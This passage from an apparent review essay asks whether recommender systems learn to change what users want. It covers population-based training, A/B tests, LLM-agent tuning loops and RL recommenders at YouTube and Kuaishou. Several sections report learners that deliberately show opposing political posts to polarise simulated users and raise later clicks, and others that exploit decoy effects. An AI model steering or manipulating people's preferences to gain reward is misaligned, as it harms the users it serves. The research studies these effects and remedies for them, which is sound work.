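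This correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues showed this with Q-learning. In this task, the learner keeps a running average of the reward after each action and chooses the action with the higher average, except for 10% of the time, when it chooses at random. If its previous action were equally likely to have been cooperation or defection, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2, so the learner would defect. But while it mostly cooperates, its cooperation usually follows cooperation and earns 0. Its occasional defections earn 1/2 and raise the average for defecting until it is higher than the average for cooperating. The learner then switches to defecting, which soon earns it −1/2 a step, so the average for defecting falls and the learner goes back to cooperating.

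In three of five runs the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, and in a larger set it did so in ten of thirty. In some runs the behaviour was still present after 50,000 steps. It persisted only when Krueger and colleagues set the initial previous action to cooperation and gave the learner an invented memory of a defection that had earned −1/2; otherwise, the learner always ended up defecting.

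A click predictor could make a similar mistake. Suppose again that a viewer clicks on item A with probability 0.5, and on item B with a probability that rises from 0.4 to 0.8 as she sees it more often. If the log comes from viewers who each saw B ten times, and the model's inputs don't include how often a viewer has seen it, the model estimates B's click probability at 0.7, the average over the ten showings. It then ranks B above A for a new viewer, as a long-horizon planner would, although she is more likely to click on A. As with the Q-learner, the mistake depends on a favourable start, here a log in which B was already common. Adding the viewer's history to the inputs, as large platforms do, removes the mistake.

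### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on an article. The top article makes users of the same type as this user more interested in that type of article. It also changes how often they use the service in future, depending on how much the article interested them. The recommender is a small neural network trained by ordinary supervised learning to predict which article the user will choose.

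The experiment had 20 trials, each with 20 learners, and every learner had its own copy of the user population. In one version of each trial, the learners trained independently. In the other, population-based training compared their accuracy every ten steps and replaced the worst networks with copies of the best.

With selection, accuracy rose faster. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually made up almost the whole audience.

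Better predictors might change users more for reasons unrelated to selection, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at the same accuracy. The learners under selection had caused more change than the independent ones above 60% accuracy, but less at low accuracy. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that selection reveals.

Like Jiang and colleagues, Krueger and colleagues built the change in users into their simulation. The result held with other settings as long as the user types began in roughly equal numbers and the audience changed faster than individual interests did. The loop also selected for accuracy, whereas a company might select for viewing time.

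### Moving learners between environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step, in a fixed rotation. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to the same copy in that time. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then raises the score of the next learner to use that copy, which is a competitor.

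This brought failures in both unit tests down to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. It also stopped the Q-learners from mostly cooperating, though one population, of ten learners with an interval of one step, still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the news simulation, swapping made no noticeable difference to the drift under population-based training, and it slowed learning when there was no selection. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable there because the audiences become too different. A network that has adapted to an audience of mainly one type of user may do badly with an audience of mainly another type.

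### What an A/B test gives credit for

A company's A/B test is also a selection loop. Suppose a company tests two versions of a recommender for ten days, keeping each viewer on one version and showing them one item a day. The first version always shows B. The second shows whichever item the viewer is currently more likely to click, or A if they are tied. The first gets 7.0 clicks per viewer and the second gets 5.0, so the company launches the first, which changes viewers' tastes. A two-day test would have favoured the second version, and a three-day test would have ended in a tie.

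Now suppose the company randomly reassigns every viewer to one of the two versions each day. Once a viewer has seen B twice, both versions show it to her and get the same clicks, whichever version gave her the taste for it. The versions differ only in the first showing of B, when the first version gets 0.1 fewer clicks. The second version therefore scores slightly higher, and the first no longer gets credit for changing viewers.

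Daily reassignment removes the credit only if both versions can use the new taste. If the second version could show only A, the first would still win the reassigned test, with about 0.61 clicks a day to the second's 0.50. That lead is roughly half of what it would be under fixed assignment.

Tests commonly keep people in one group for about a week. Kuaishou tested OneRec on 5% of its traffic for one week, according to the *OneRec Technical Report*. *CS3* (2026) describes tests on 10% of an advertising recommender's traffic for more than seven days. At about 400 videos a day, the average in the sleep-reminder experiment, a user receives about 2,800 in a week. A week-long test of total viewing gives equal weight to time spent on the first and last of those videos, but a reinforcement learner with a discount factor of 0.99 gives almost no weight to a reward 2,800 steps away.

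A week is still a short time for users' tastes to change. If a version reduces viewing in the first week and makes up the loss only in the third, it will look worse in a one-week test. The test favors changes that increase viewing quickly, as well as those that don't reduce it at first.

The tests can also detect small effects. According to the *OneRec Technical Report*, Kuaishou treats even a 0.1% change in time spent in the app as statistically significant. For someone who watches an hour a day, that is 3.6 seconds.

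### Automated selection loops since 2025

Engineers used to choose nearly all the versions that entered such tests. Companies now use large language models to propose and test changes, so they can compare more versions.

At YouTube, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe the arrangement as a problem with two levels:

θ*(Φ) = the θ that minimises the training loss under configuration Φ

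Φ* = the Φ that maximises M(θ*(Φ))

As before, θ is the model's parameters. Φ is everything engineers normally decide, including the network's architecture and how the model's training reward is defined. M is the company's main metrics, measured on live users. Even if the training loss doesn't reward changing users, M may, because those users have been using the new version. One AI agent screens proposals on logged data, and another chooses which to test live. People supply the initial idea and review the results.

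Screening updates on logs weakens selection for changing users, because an update that helps only by altering people's tastes has no advantage on past data. But YouTube has also skipped this step. In one case, the agents tuned four settings of the reward using only live results and found an improvement in two weeks. Engineers had tried by hand for several months without finding one that improved both of their target metrics.

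Other companies apply selection to different parts of the system. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents for Google Discover, a feed of articles and videos, that adjust the weights of the ranking formula through repeated live tests without changing the models' trained parameters. *A/B Agent* (2026) does similar tuning for online shops. In *Weight Coding* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent at Pinterest instead edits the parameters of trained models directly. In *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026), agents at NetEase, a Chinese games company, write and evaluate changes to the models of a gaming community app.

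| Selection loop | What it selects | How many candidates | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated news recommender (Krueger and colleagues) | Parameters | 20 learners, compared every 10 steps | Accuracy on users the learner has influenced |
| YouTube (Wang and colleagues) | Training methods, architectures, reward definitions | About 100 experiments a week, against 1 to 10 by hand | Logged data, then live metrics and engineers |
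| Google Discover (Wu and colleagues) | Ranking weights and other settings | Batches of proposals in successive live tests | Live metrics |
| Pinterest (Hou and colleagues) | Parameters | About 190,000 offline, nine versions live for about a week | Logged engagement, then engineers |
| NetEase (Zhang and colleagues) | Model code and training | 1,586 offline evaluations, nine launches | Offline metrics, then engineers |

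None of the four companies' loops has all the features that made population-based training effective in the experiments. Pinterest's agent selects parameters in very large numbers, but it does so using logs. Its live tests involved only nine versions, and their results don't automatically guide the next round of edits. YouTube and Google select on live behaviour, but they carry over only a configuration from one round to the next. When YouTube trains a model under a new configuration, the training loss determines the parameters again. Unlike population-based training, a loop that selects configurations therefore can't directly preserve a lucky set of parameters.

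Selection also doesn't reward changing users if a company does all of it offline. *ACT* (2025) describes a system that recomputes its ranking weights regularly, for example daily, but chooses them using an offline estimate from existing data. The system can adapt to users who have changed without favoring any set of weights for having changed those users.

Settings allow less precise control than parameters. A weight in the ranking formula applies to everyone, so it can't encode a plan to show one viewer a certain video first and a different one next week. It can still have a large effect on what people see. Hou and colleagues changed a single coefficient in their Pinterest model and raised the share of recent posts among the top ten results from 2% to 70% in offline tests. If seeing more of some kind of content gives people a taste for it, a loop that tunes such a coefficient on live results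 could detect that effect.

### Can noisy launch decisions find a subtle strategy?

Launch decisions may contain too little information to produce a strategy of changing users. Each decision is a yes or a no, so a hundred of them provide at most 100 bits, while a large model has millions or billions of parameters. *RecHarness* (2026) also describes each trial of a proposed change as costly and noisy, and says that agents left to choose their own direction have low success rates. The improvements agents do find tend to be mundane. *AutoRSE* (2026) reports that current agents achieve most of their improvements through engineering-level refinements, and several of the gains at YouTube came from changes such as a different training algorithm.

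Noise is also a problem when a company compares many versions, because the one with the best measured result has usually been helped by luck. At NetEase, an accepted version becomes the baseline for later offline experiments, so lucky results accumulate and the record shows steady progress that may not be real. Zhang and colleagues call this the "KEEP ratchet". A long series of successful launches is therefore weak evidence that the launched versions improved anything, let alone that they changed users.

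This objection is convincing for an elaborate strategy that treats each viewer differently, but less so for a slight general tendency, which selection can strengthen without any single test detecting it. As an invented example, suppose the versions a company tests differ in measured viewing time for three independent reasons: how well they match videos to viewers (standard deviation 0.03%), how they change viewers' tastes (0.01%), and measurement error (0.02%). The company launches the best of every ten versions.

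If the effects of better matching, changed tastes and luck are all normally distributed, the average launch appears to raise viewing by 0.058%. Wang and colleagues report similar gains, of 0.05% or 0.06%, for four of their changes on YouTube's broadest metric. Each effect contributes in proportion to its variance, and the variances are in the ratio 9 : 1 : 4, so better matching contributes 0.037%, changed tastes 0.004% and luck 0.016%. A test that can detect 0.05% has no chance of detecting 0.004%. But after 100 launches, if the effects add up, better matching would have raised viewing time by about 3.7%, and changed tastes would have raised it by about 0.4% without anyone at the company intending or knowing about it.

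If each launch requires testing ten versions, 100 launches require 1,000 tests. Engineers running ten tests a week would need about two years, and a system running 100 a week would need ten weeks. The published loops launch changes far less often than that. Wang and colleagues list nine changes across two parts of YouTube, and NetEase's 1,586 evaluations led to nine launches. A large company with many teams may launch hundreds of changes a year, but those teams work on different parts of the system, often with different goals.

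The calculation also assumes that changes in taste affect viewing within the test period. If they take months, a one-week test doesn't select for them. Even if their effects on viewing time add up, the changes may not combine into one large change in what people want. One launch might give some viewers a taste for longer videos and the next might give others a taste for live sport. Selection would push people steadily in one direction only if the same kind of change kept being rewarded, as Russell supposes happens with more extreme political views. Wang and colleagues report the size of each gain at YouTube, but not how much came from better matching and how much from changes in viewers' tastes.

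## Why long-horizon reinforcement learning is expected to steer users, and what simulations show

Reinforcement learning with a long horizon puts the reward for changing users into the training objective. Testing and tuning reward such changes indirectly, by keeping whole versions of the system that happen to cause them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the general argument a formal setting. The usual model of step-by-step decisions has a fixed reward function. The 2024 paper lets a person's preferences change along with everything else. With u for the preferences, s for the rest of the situation and a for the system's action, the model contains the probability

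T(sₜ₊₁, uₜ₊₁ | sₜ, uₜ, aₜ)

Tomorrow's preferences depend on today's action, so a system that maximises reward over many steps has a reason to care which preferences it produces.

For a recommender, let r(a) be the clicks it expects now from item a, and V(a) the discounted clicks it expects from the next step onwards if it shows a and then chooses as well as possible. It should show item b instead of a when

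γ[V(b) − V(a)] > r(a) − r(b)

The right-hand side is the immediate reward lost by choosing b, and the left-hand side is the later reward gained. V(b) may be higher because the system learns something about the viewer from b, because b keeps her in the app, or because b changes what she wants. The formula does not distinguish between these gains. So if a preference shift adds more reward later than it loses now, the optimal policy includes it, as happens with item B in the earlier example once the horizon reaches four steps.

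This follows from the meaning of "optimal", but a real learner needs more than a long horizon to get close to the optimal policy.

A long-horizon recommender needs training data that contain the shift in what users want. A company that trains off-policy, on logs produced by older recommenders, can learn only from what those recommenders showed. If random exploration shows B in one step out of twenty, the chance that a new viewer gets B four times in a row is about six in a million.

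The learner also needs a state, meaning a summary of the viewer, that tracks the shift. If the state includes how often she has seen B, the learner can combine data from one viewer's first showing and another viewer's fourth, so no single viewer has to have seen the whole sequence. Without such a record, the rise in B's click rate looks like noise. Engineers can't just leave the record out. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that reinforcement learning can't account for later rewards without information about past behaviour.

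Finally, the algorithm has to credit later clicks to the recommendation that caused the shift. With a discount factor of 0.99 per video, a click 400 videos later has less than 2% of the weight of a click now, even if only one day has passed.

### User tampering in a simulated news feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation that meets all of these conditions. Their recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each. The five users are strong left, moderate left, centrist, moderate right and strong right. The strong left user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others.

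When a left-wing or right-wing user sees a post from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies her probability of clicking on her own side's posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping the probability at 0.75. The centrist user doesn't react this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research by Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

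The recommender has no access to these probabilities. Its state consists of six counts, which record how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked. Even six counts give nearly two million possible states. Each click earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.999, so the last click counts for 97% as much as the first.

The learner uses Q-learning, this time with a separate estimate for every state. Q(s, a) is the total reward it expects after showing a in state s, and it corrects an estimate after every step:

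Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α sets the size of the correction, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the posts a′ the recommender could show there. Because the correction includes this maximum, if a state in which the user has seen many opposing posts leads to more clicks, its higher value passes back step by step to the posts that led there.

The policy it learned for left-wing users has three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it shows mostly left-wing and centrist posts and infers what kind of user she is. In the second quarter, it shows mostly right-wing posts, which she rarely clicks on. In the second half, it shows left-wing posts, which she now clicks on more often. For right-wing users, left and right are swapped, while the centrist user gets mostly centrist posts. Because the policy gives up clicks in the second quarter and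 gains them later by changing the user, the learner is, in the terms of Krueger and colleagues, pursuing the incentive to change what users want.

An invented polarisation factor of exactly 1.1 gives an idea of what the detour is worth with the strong left user:

| Policy | Expected clicks from 30 posts |
|---|---|
| 7 posts to identify the user, then 23 left-wing posts | 11.0 |
| 7 posts to identify the user, 7 right-wing posts, then 16 left-wing posts | 14.5 |
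| 10 random posts, then 20 from the source with the best click rate so far | 13.3 |

The seven right-wing posts get 0.7 clicks, while left-wing posts would have gotten 2.8. But the right-wing posts raise the user's click probability to its maximum of 0.75, so the last sixteen posts get 12 clicks instead of 6.4.

Kasirzadeh and Evans used the policy that starts with random posts as a crude baseline. It earned about as much as the learned policy in their experiment, yet the learner settled on tampering every time they retrained it. They see this as a further reason to worry, because a safer policy with similar rewards was available. But the baseline also polarises people by accident, because ten random posts include about three from the opposing side. In the invented example, it would get only 10.0 clicks if opposing posts had no effect. So the similar rewards don't show that a recommender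 could do as well without changing what its users want.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested the policy on four users who were not in the training data and saw the same phases. This is weaker evidence of generality than it sounds, because the policy responds only to the six counts, and new users can produce the same counts as old ones.

The experiment uses tabular Q-learning rather than a neural network because the tabular form provably converges to the optimal policy. The results are therefore better evidence about what is optimal in the simulated world than about what a large neural network would find, and the paper recommends repeating the experiment with deep Q-learning.

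Kasirzadeh and Evans think most remedies for systems that tamper with their own reward function don't transfer to recommenders, because a recommender counts clicks correctly but changes the person who clicks. Several of the remedies also require that the user's hidden preferences have no effect on what the system later observes, which would prevent a recommender from learning anything about her. They think one idea might transfer, the proposal by Everitt and colleagues to reward clicks predicted from the user's original preferences. But Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change for their own reasons. If someone becomes interested in politics, a system tied to her old preferences would keep hiding political content from her.

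### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues (2022) tried to allow for such natural change. They wanted a company to be able to estimate how a recommender would change people's preferences before launching it, and to penalise changes the company had no reason to trust.

Their simulation places content types and user preferences on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between them, so a perfect match is worth 1 and the exact opposite −1. Users' preferences started around 130°, and their choices were less random when their preferences were near 80° or 270°. A random feed mostly moved users toward 80°, while the long-horizon learner mostly moved them toward 270°. An item at 270° is worth −0.77 to a user still at 130°, which is why the long-horizon learner's recommendations scored below zero when measured against users' initial preferences.

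Carroll and colleagues adapted their simulated users' behaviour from an economic theory in which people partly choose their preferences for convenience. Each user expects future pages to contain more of whatever dominates the current one, and leans towards preferences that such pages would satisfy. The recommender can therefore shift a user's preferences by changing what she expects to see.

A company can observe the lists it recommends and the choices users make, but not their preferences. Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 logged sequences of ten steps and trained a neural network on 7,500 of them to estimate each user's next preferences from the user's history. They assumed a known formula for how preferences produce choices, so they could check the estimates against the logged choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they had it pick a list, simulated the user's choice,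 added both to the history and repeated the process. The forecasts were close to those of a method that knew the true rules, and they remained fairly accurate when the choice formula was somewhat wrong. However, the logs were unusually informative because half of them came from a policy that picked types of content at random.

"Safe shifts" are changes that the designer is willing to trust. Carroll and colleagues used two reference points. One was the user's initial preferences u₀, which amounts to no change at all. The other was uʳ, the preferences she would have had after random recommendations, as a rough stand-in for life without a recommender. They then trained on

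r(uₜ) + r(u₀) + r(uʳₜ)

where r(u) is the value of the chosen item to someone with preferences u. An item earns the most if it suits the user as she is, as she was and as she would have become with a random feed.

| Value of the recommendations by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
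| Preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon learner has the lowest sum without the penalty but the highest with it. Looking ahead lets it foresee and avoid the shifts that would be penalised. So a long horizon is dangerous only when the objective ignores how people change. However, the penalised learners were trained to maximise this same sum, so their high scores show that the penalty works as a training signal, not that the sum measures anyone's welfare.

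Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is a 30% drop, from 7.49 to 5.28, and few companies would accept a loss anywhere near that size.

The penalty still worked when the learner trained only on users simulated by the neural network. The network ranked the penalised and unpenalised learners correctly, but it overestimated the unpenalised learner's sum as 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised learner was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The error may have been larger for the unpenalised learner because that learner moved users further from anything in the logs. If so, a company's forecasts would be least reliable for the recommenders it most needs to detect.

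The choice of reference point is also disputable, because a random feed influences people too. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe shifts will flag some harmless changes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a related rule that limits both the total divergence from a baseline policy and the size of any single step. Where preferences are hidden, it suggests comparing what people would choose in a fixed situation, which is close to the definition of a preference shift used here.

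### Understanding users or exploiting them

A recommender can get more clicks by learning users' preferences better or by exploiting weaknesses in how they choose. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) introduces a benchmark called Mirror to tell these apart. Mirror first shows each simulated user every item on its own and records her favourites. It then trains a recommender on the users and measures what share of their clicks goes to those favourites. If clicks rise while that share falls, the benchmark counts the gain as manipulation. To measure preference shift, it repeats the single-item test later and compares the two rankings of favourites, with 0 for no change and 1 for no overlap.

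One experiment offers travellers three options: a fast, expensive one, which is their favourite; a slow, cheap one; and a decoy that is slower and more expensive than the cheap one. Listing the favourite last, after the cheap option and the decoy, raised the average click rate from 0.256 to 0.264 and cut the favourite's share of clicks from 50% to 24%. The travellers' preferences did not change, and even a learner that optimises only immediate reward can exploit this effect.

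Another experiment runs for twenty rounds. Users have limited time, and better items use up less of it, so users who see better items stay longer. Zhu and colleagues generated training data with two hand-written rules. One followed users' initial interests, and the other chose topics by planning for total clicks over the remaining rounds. They then trained two click predictors on equal amounts of both kinds of data.

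| Recommender | Click rate | Share of clicks on initial favourites | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that follows initial interests | 0.363 | 67% | 0.002 |
| Click predictor without user history | 0.373 | 53% | 0.007 |
| Click predictor with recent clicks as input | 0.383 | 32% | 0.014 |
| Planner | 0.386 | 28% | 0.020 |

In the first nine rounds, the planner got fewer clicks than the rule that followed initial interests, but from the tenth round on it got more. Russell's argument implies this exchange of early clicks for later ones.

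More surprisingly, the click predictor that took recent clicks as input ended up close to the planner, even though both click predictors learned only to predict the next click. In Zhu and colleagues' other experiments, too, how far a learner departed from users' favourites depended heavily on the recommender that had produced its training data. A company that replaces a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one, but trains it on the old logs, may therefore keep some of the old recommender's effects.

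The shifts in this experiment are very small, at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmark also uses a broad definition of manipulation. The planner gained by moving people towards better items, and some of them might have been grateful for that. The history student who came to love statistics would count as manipulated under this definition, because her later choices differed from her first ones.

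Zhu and colleagues also used a user model that other researchers had fitted to logs from NetEase's games. Compared with a rule that followed users' initial preferences, a reinforcement learner raised the click rate from 0.44 to 0.55 and lowered the share of clicks on initial favourites from nearly 100% to 57%. Preferences shifted by 0.77 under the learner, but by 0.65 even under the rule. The experiment tested only a neural network that imitated users' logged behaviour, though Zhu and colleagues conclude that real users can be manipulated.

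### Long-term gains that need no shift

A recommender trained with reinforcement learning can outperform a myopic one without changing what users want. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, whose tastes never change and who leave after the first item they dislike. The first type likes items in category 1 with probability 0.95 and items in category 2 with probability 0.79. For the second type, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.81.

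A myopic recommender chooses category 2, which users like 80% of the time on average, compared with 52.5% for category 1. Users then enjoy about 4.0 items each before they leave. A recommender that plans ahead always shows category 1, which raises the average to about 9.6 because half of the users enjoy 19 items, even though the other half leave almost at once.

Recent simulations usually report a higher long-run reward, but this is not evidence of steering. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) tests a learner in KuaiSim, a simulator of short-video users. Sessions last for up to 20 interactions and end early if the content is too uniform, so a learner can raise its reward just by varying what it shows. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) reports that clicks in the same simulator varied little from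 user to user, though likes varied more. If simulated users nearly all click alike, their clicks can't tell us much about whether anyone's taste has changed.

*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) comes closer to a test of steering because its simulated users respond to their own histories. When the researchers changed five-star ratings in a user's record to one star, the simulated engagement with a related item also changed. But the paper compares recommenders by their cumulative reward over ten turns, which can rise because a recommender matches users' preferences better or because it steers them. Scoring the same recommendations by users' initial preferences, as Carroll and colleagues did, would help separate the two.

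### The objection that simulated users are malleable by construction

In every simulation that shows steering, researchers programmed or fitted simulated users who could be steered, and Carroll and colleagues did so deliberately. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), the formula for opinions moves everyone who starts above the midpoint of the scale towards one extreme and everyone who starts below it towards the other.

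A different assumption about users gives the opposite outcome. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a user who gradually uses the recommender less, and her opinion returns to where it began. The follow-up, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), adds that she also loses the benefit of the content, so the strategy suits people who care a lot about keeping their original opinion. A recommender would have much less to gain from steering such users, since they respond by clicking less.

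Sparr (2022) raises this objection to his own simulation. He writes that his master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, is not meant to prove that this kind of tampering is happening, or even that it is possible with current algorithms and models of users. He deliberately rewarded some of his agents for manipulating users, so his work is about what a malicious operator might do. It can't show that an agent rewarded only for clicks would do the same.

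Kasirzadeh and Evans can answer the objection better because they rewarded their learner only for clicks. They built the polarisation effect into the simulated users, but they didn't program the learner to use it. The learner found a strategy that loses clicks at first and recovers them later because the user has changed. Since the simulation is a test of the learner, its users have to be changeable but don't have to resemble real people.

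This supports two of the five premises in Russell's argument, the ones about algorithms. The simulations assume the two premises about people, and they can't establish that any recommender in use behaves this way.

Even the test of whether a learner can find the strategy was easy. For the detour to yield more clicks overall from the strong left user, seven right-wing posts have to raise her probability of clicking on the next sixteen left-wing posts from 0.40 to more than 0.53. A learner that can replay a 30-post session as often as it likes will detect an effect of that size, whereas the doubts on the Effective Altruism Forum were about gains small enough to be lost in noise.

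## Reinforcement learning recommenders in actual use

Several companies have trained recommenders on rewards based on users' later behaviour and published enough about the training to show what each one is rewarded for. The best known is a YouTube system from 2019.

### YouTube's candidate generator

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that picked from millions of videos for YouTube's home page and the panel beside a playing video. It was one of many candidate generators, and a separate ranking model decided which of its choices people saw. The model was trained with REINFORCE, which makes a choice more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it, in this case the discounted sum of rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours. The individual rewards reflected several kinds of user activity and were zero for a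 video the user did not click. A video could therefore get credit for what the user watched later that evening, but not for what they watched the following week.

The learner trained off-policy, on logs that YouTube collected every few hours and that came partly from other recommenders. It could not try out a new policy on viewers during training. Chen and colleagues tested three improvements in turn. In the first, 5% of users received recommendations drawn at random according to the policy's probabilities, and a model trained partly on their reactions raised viewing time by 0.07%. The second corrected for the difference between the old recommendations in the log and those the new policy would make. It had no significant effect on viewing time, but people watched 0.53% more videos.

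The third, the top-K correction, brought the largest gain. A page has room for many videos, but the standard method puts nearly all the probability on the single best one. Chen and colleagues multiplied each update by

K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹

where π is the video's current probability and K was 16. An unlikely video gets updates sixteen times as large as before. Once its probability reaches 0.3, the multiplier is only about 0.08, which leaves room for other videos to rise. Viewing time went up by 0.85%, while the number of videos watched fell by 0.16%.

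In each test, both versions of the recommender had the same reward function. The 0.85% therefore measures the effect of a better way of filling a page. It does not show whether looking 4 to 10 hours ahead brought more viewing than looking one click ahead.

### What the gradient estimator gives credit for

To learn from an old policy's logs, a learner can give more weight to whatever the new policy would do more often. If β is the old policy and π the new one, the full weight for the recommendation at step t is

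ω = [d_π(sₜ) / d_β(sₜ)] × [π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ)] × ∏ₖ₍ₖ>ₜ₎ [π(aₖ | sₖ) / β(aₖ | sₖ)]

The ratio with d compares how often the two policies bring users into state sₜ. The ratio after it compares how often they show item aₜ there. The product does the same for every later recommendation. A product of many ratios can be enormous or close to zero, which makes training unstable, so Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for aₜ. Averaged over the logs, the gradient is then roughly

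∇J ≈ Σₛ d_β(s) Σₐ π(a | s) Q_β(s, a) ∇log π(a | s)

Q_β(s, a) is the expected reward from showing item a in state s and then letting the old recommenders choose everything that follows. The estimator therefore accounts for the effect of changing one recommendation but not the effect of changing a sequence of them.

The earlier example shows why this makes it harder to learn a plan. Item A's click probability stays at 0.5, while each showing of item B raises B's by 0.1, from 0.4 up to 0.8. Suppose each viewer gets ten recommendations, all clicks count equally, and the old policy shows B at random 5% of the time. Showing B first to a new viewer loses 0.1 clicks. The old policy then shows B only 0.45 more times on average, so her increased taste for B adds about 0.045 clicks. The total is 0.055 lower than if she had seen A first, so training moves the policy away from B. Showing B every time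 would have brought 7.0 clicks, compared with 5.0 for always showing A, but the estimate doesn't cover that plan.

Repeatedly retraining and redeploying the recommender can bring the plan back. A viewer who has already seen B once is equally likely to click on either item, so showing B again loses no clicks now and gains a few later. After one round of training, the recommender shows A to new viewers and B to anyone who has seen B before. Suppose the company deploys this version and still shows B at random to 5% of new viewers. In the new logs, viewers who are shown B first see B at every later step and produce 7.0 clicks in total, while those shown A first produce about 5.3. The next round of training therefore favours B from the start. Two rounds produce a plan that one round could not, although each round changes only one recommendation at a time.

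With the full weights, the learner could have found the plan in a single round, but only from very noisy data. If the new policy always showed B, each B in the old log would have a ratio of 1/0.05 = 20, and four in a row would have a weight of 20⁴ = 160,000. Chen and colleagues capped even the single ratio at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

Leaving out the ratio with d has a similar effect. In the example, fewer than 1% of viewers in the old log had seen B three times before their last recommendation. Such viewers would be common under a policy that steered people towards B, but training still weights them by their small share under the old policy. The bias is small as long as the new policy stays close to the old one, so frequent small updates follow the true gradient more closely than occasional large ones.

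At YouTube, redeployment could restore only part of the plan, because other recommenders and the ranking model also determined what a viewer saw next. Chen and colleagues also left unclicked videos out of the state, on the grounds that users are unlikely to notice them. As a result, the state did not distinguish a viewer who had seen B twice without clicking from one who had never seen it.

Newer methods restore some of the missing weights. Matveev and colleagues keep the ratios for several later recommendations and report that this raises the estimated reward per session compared with keeping only one. They tested this on a public dataset of music listening, not on a live service.

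### "Toward a different state"

In 2019 the New York Times reported a remark by Minmin Chen, the first author of the YouTube paper, about leading users "toward a different state", which could easily be read as an admission that YouTube was changing what people want. One practitioner pointed out in reply that REINFORCE is only the algorithm's name, and the name is no evidence that YouTube reinforces anybody's opinions. But that reply doesn't address Chen's remark, which is about users' states.

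In the YouTube paper, a state is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the videos a user has clicked on, so it changes whenever she watches something. A viewer who discovers the clock repair channel moves to a different state even if she would have liked the channel just as much a year ago. Chen and colleagues also meant the state to capture users' evolving interests, and the training does reward recommendations that lead to states in which people watch more. The remark therefore accurately describes what the objective rewards, but people may reach those states through new information, a passing mood or a change in preferences. The paper's simulations can't distinguish these causes, because in them recommendations have no effect on the user's state.

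### Kuaishou's value of a user and an author

A model at Kuaishou has a longer horizon. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, train it to estimate what all future contact between one user and one author is worth. It works at the ranking stage, on fewer than 300 candidates, and adjusts each candidate's score:

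final score = ranking score × (c + w·a)ᵇ

The learner chooses *a*, and engineers set *b*, *c* and *w*. The rewards are clicks, views of a reasonable length, follows and paid gifts. The system estimates long-term value separately for each reward.

A step in this model is one interaction between the user and the author, however long the gap between interactions. In offline tests, the best discount factor was 0.9, which gives the tenth later interaction 35% of the weight of the present one. If a viewer watches an author twice a week, that interaction is five weeks away. By contrast, the YouTube system gave a recommendation no credit for anything that happened more than ten hours later.

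The gaps made training difficult. Kuaishou stores a limited history for each user, and Li and colleagues could match only 47% of interactions with the previous one between the same two people. They therefore trained a network to predict the state at the next interaction and used its predictions in Q-learning. They proved that the resulting error in the estimated value is at most

Lε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest error in the predicted state and L is how steeply the reward can change with the state. With γ at 0.9, the bound is 100 times Lε. The actual error may be much smaller, but the guarantee leaves plenty of room for a slight effect on someone's tastes to disappear.

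Li and colleagues first tested the model offline, on simulated users fitted to Kuaishou's logs. Watch time per session was more than six times that of an ordinary ranking model, while the click rate fell from 0.59 to 0.50. In a test on 20% of the short-video feed's real users in November and December 2024, average watch time rose by only 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. An earlier test on live streams, where the company wanted follows and gifts, raised revenue by 39% (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%).

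About 400 million people use Kuaishou's feeds each day, so a 0.02% gain in retention would mean about 80,000 more active users. Li and colleagues' claim that even a gain of this size reflects millions of additional active users can't be right, because adding just one million would require a base of five billion.

The model is meant to increase what Li and colleagues call the "mutual stickiness" of users and authors. As with Spotify's podcast score, the reward doesn't depend on why a viewer comes back to an author, so the model has an incentive to change her preferences where that would bring more views. The incentive is just as narrow as Spotify's, since it covers only her attachment to that author.

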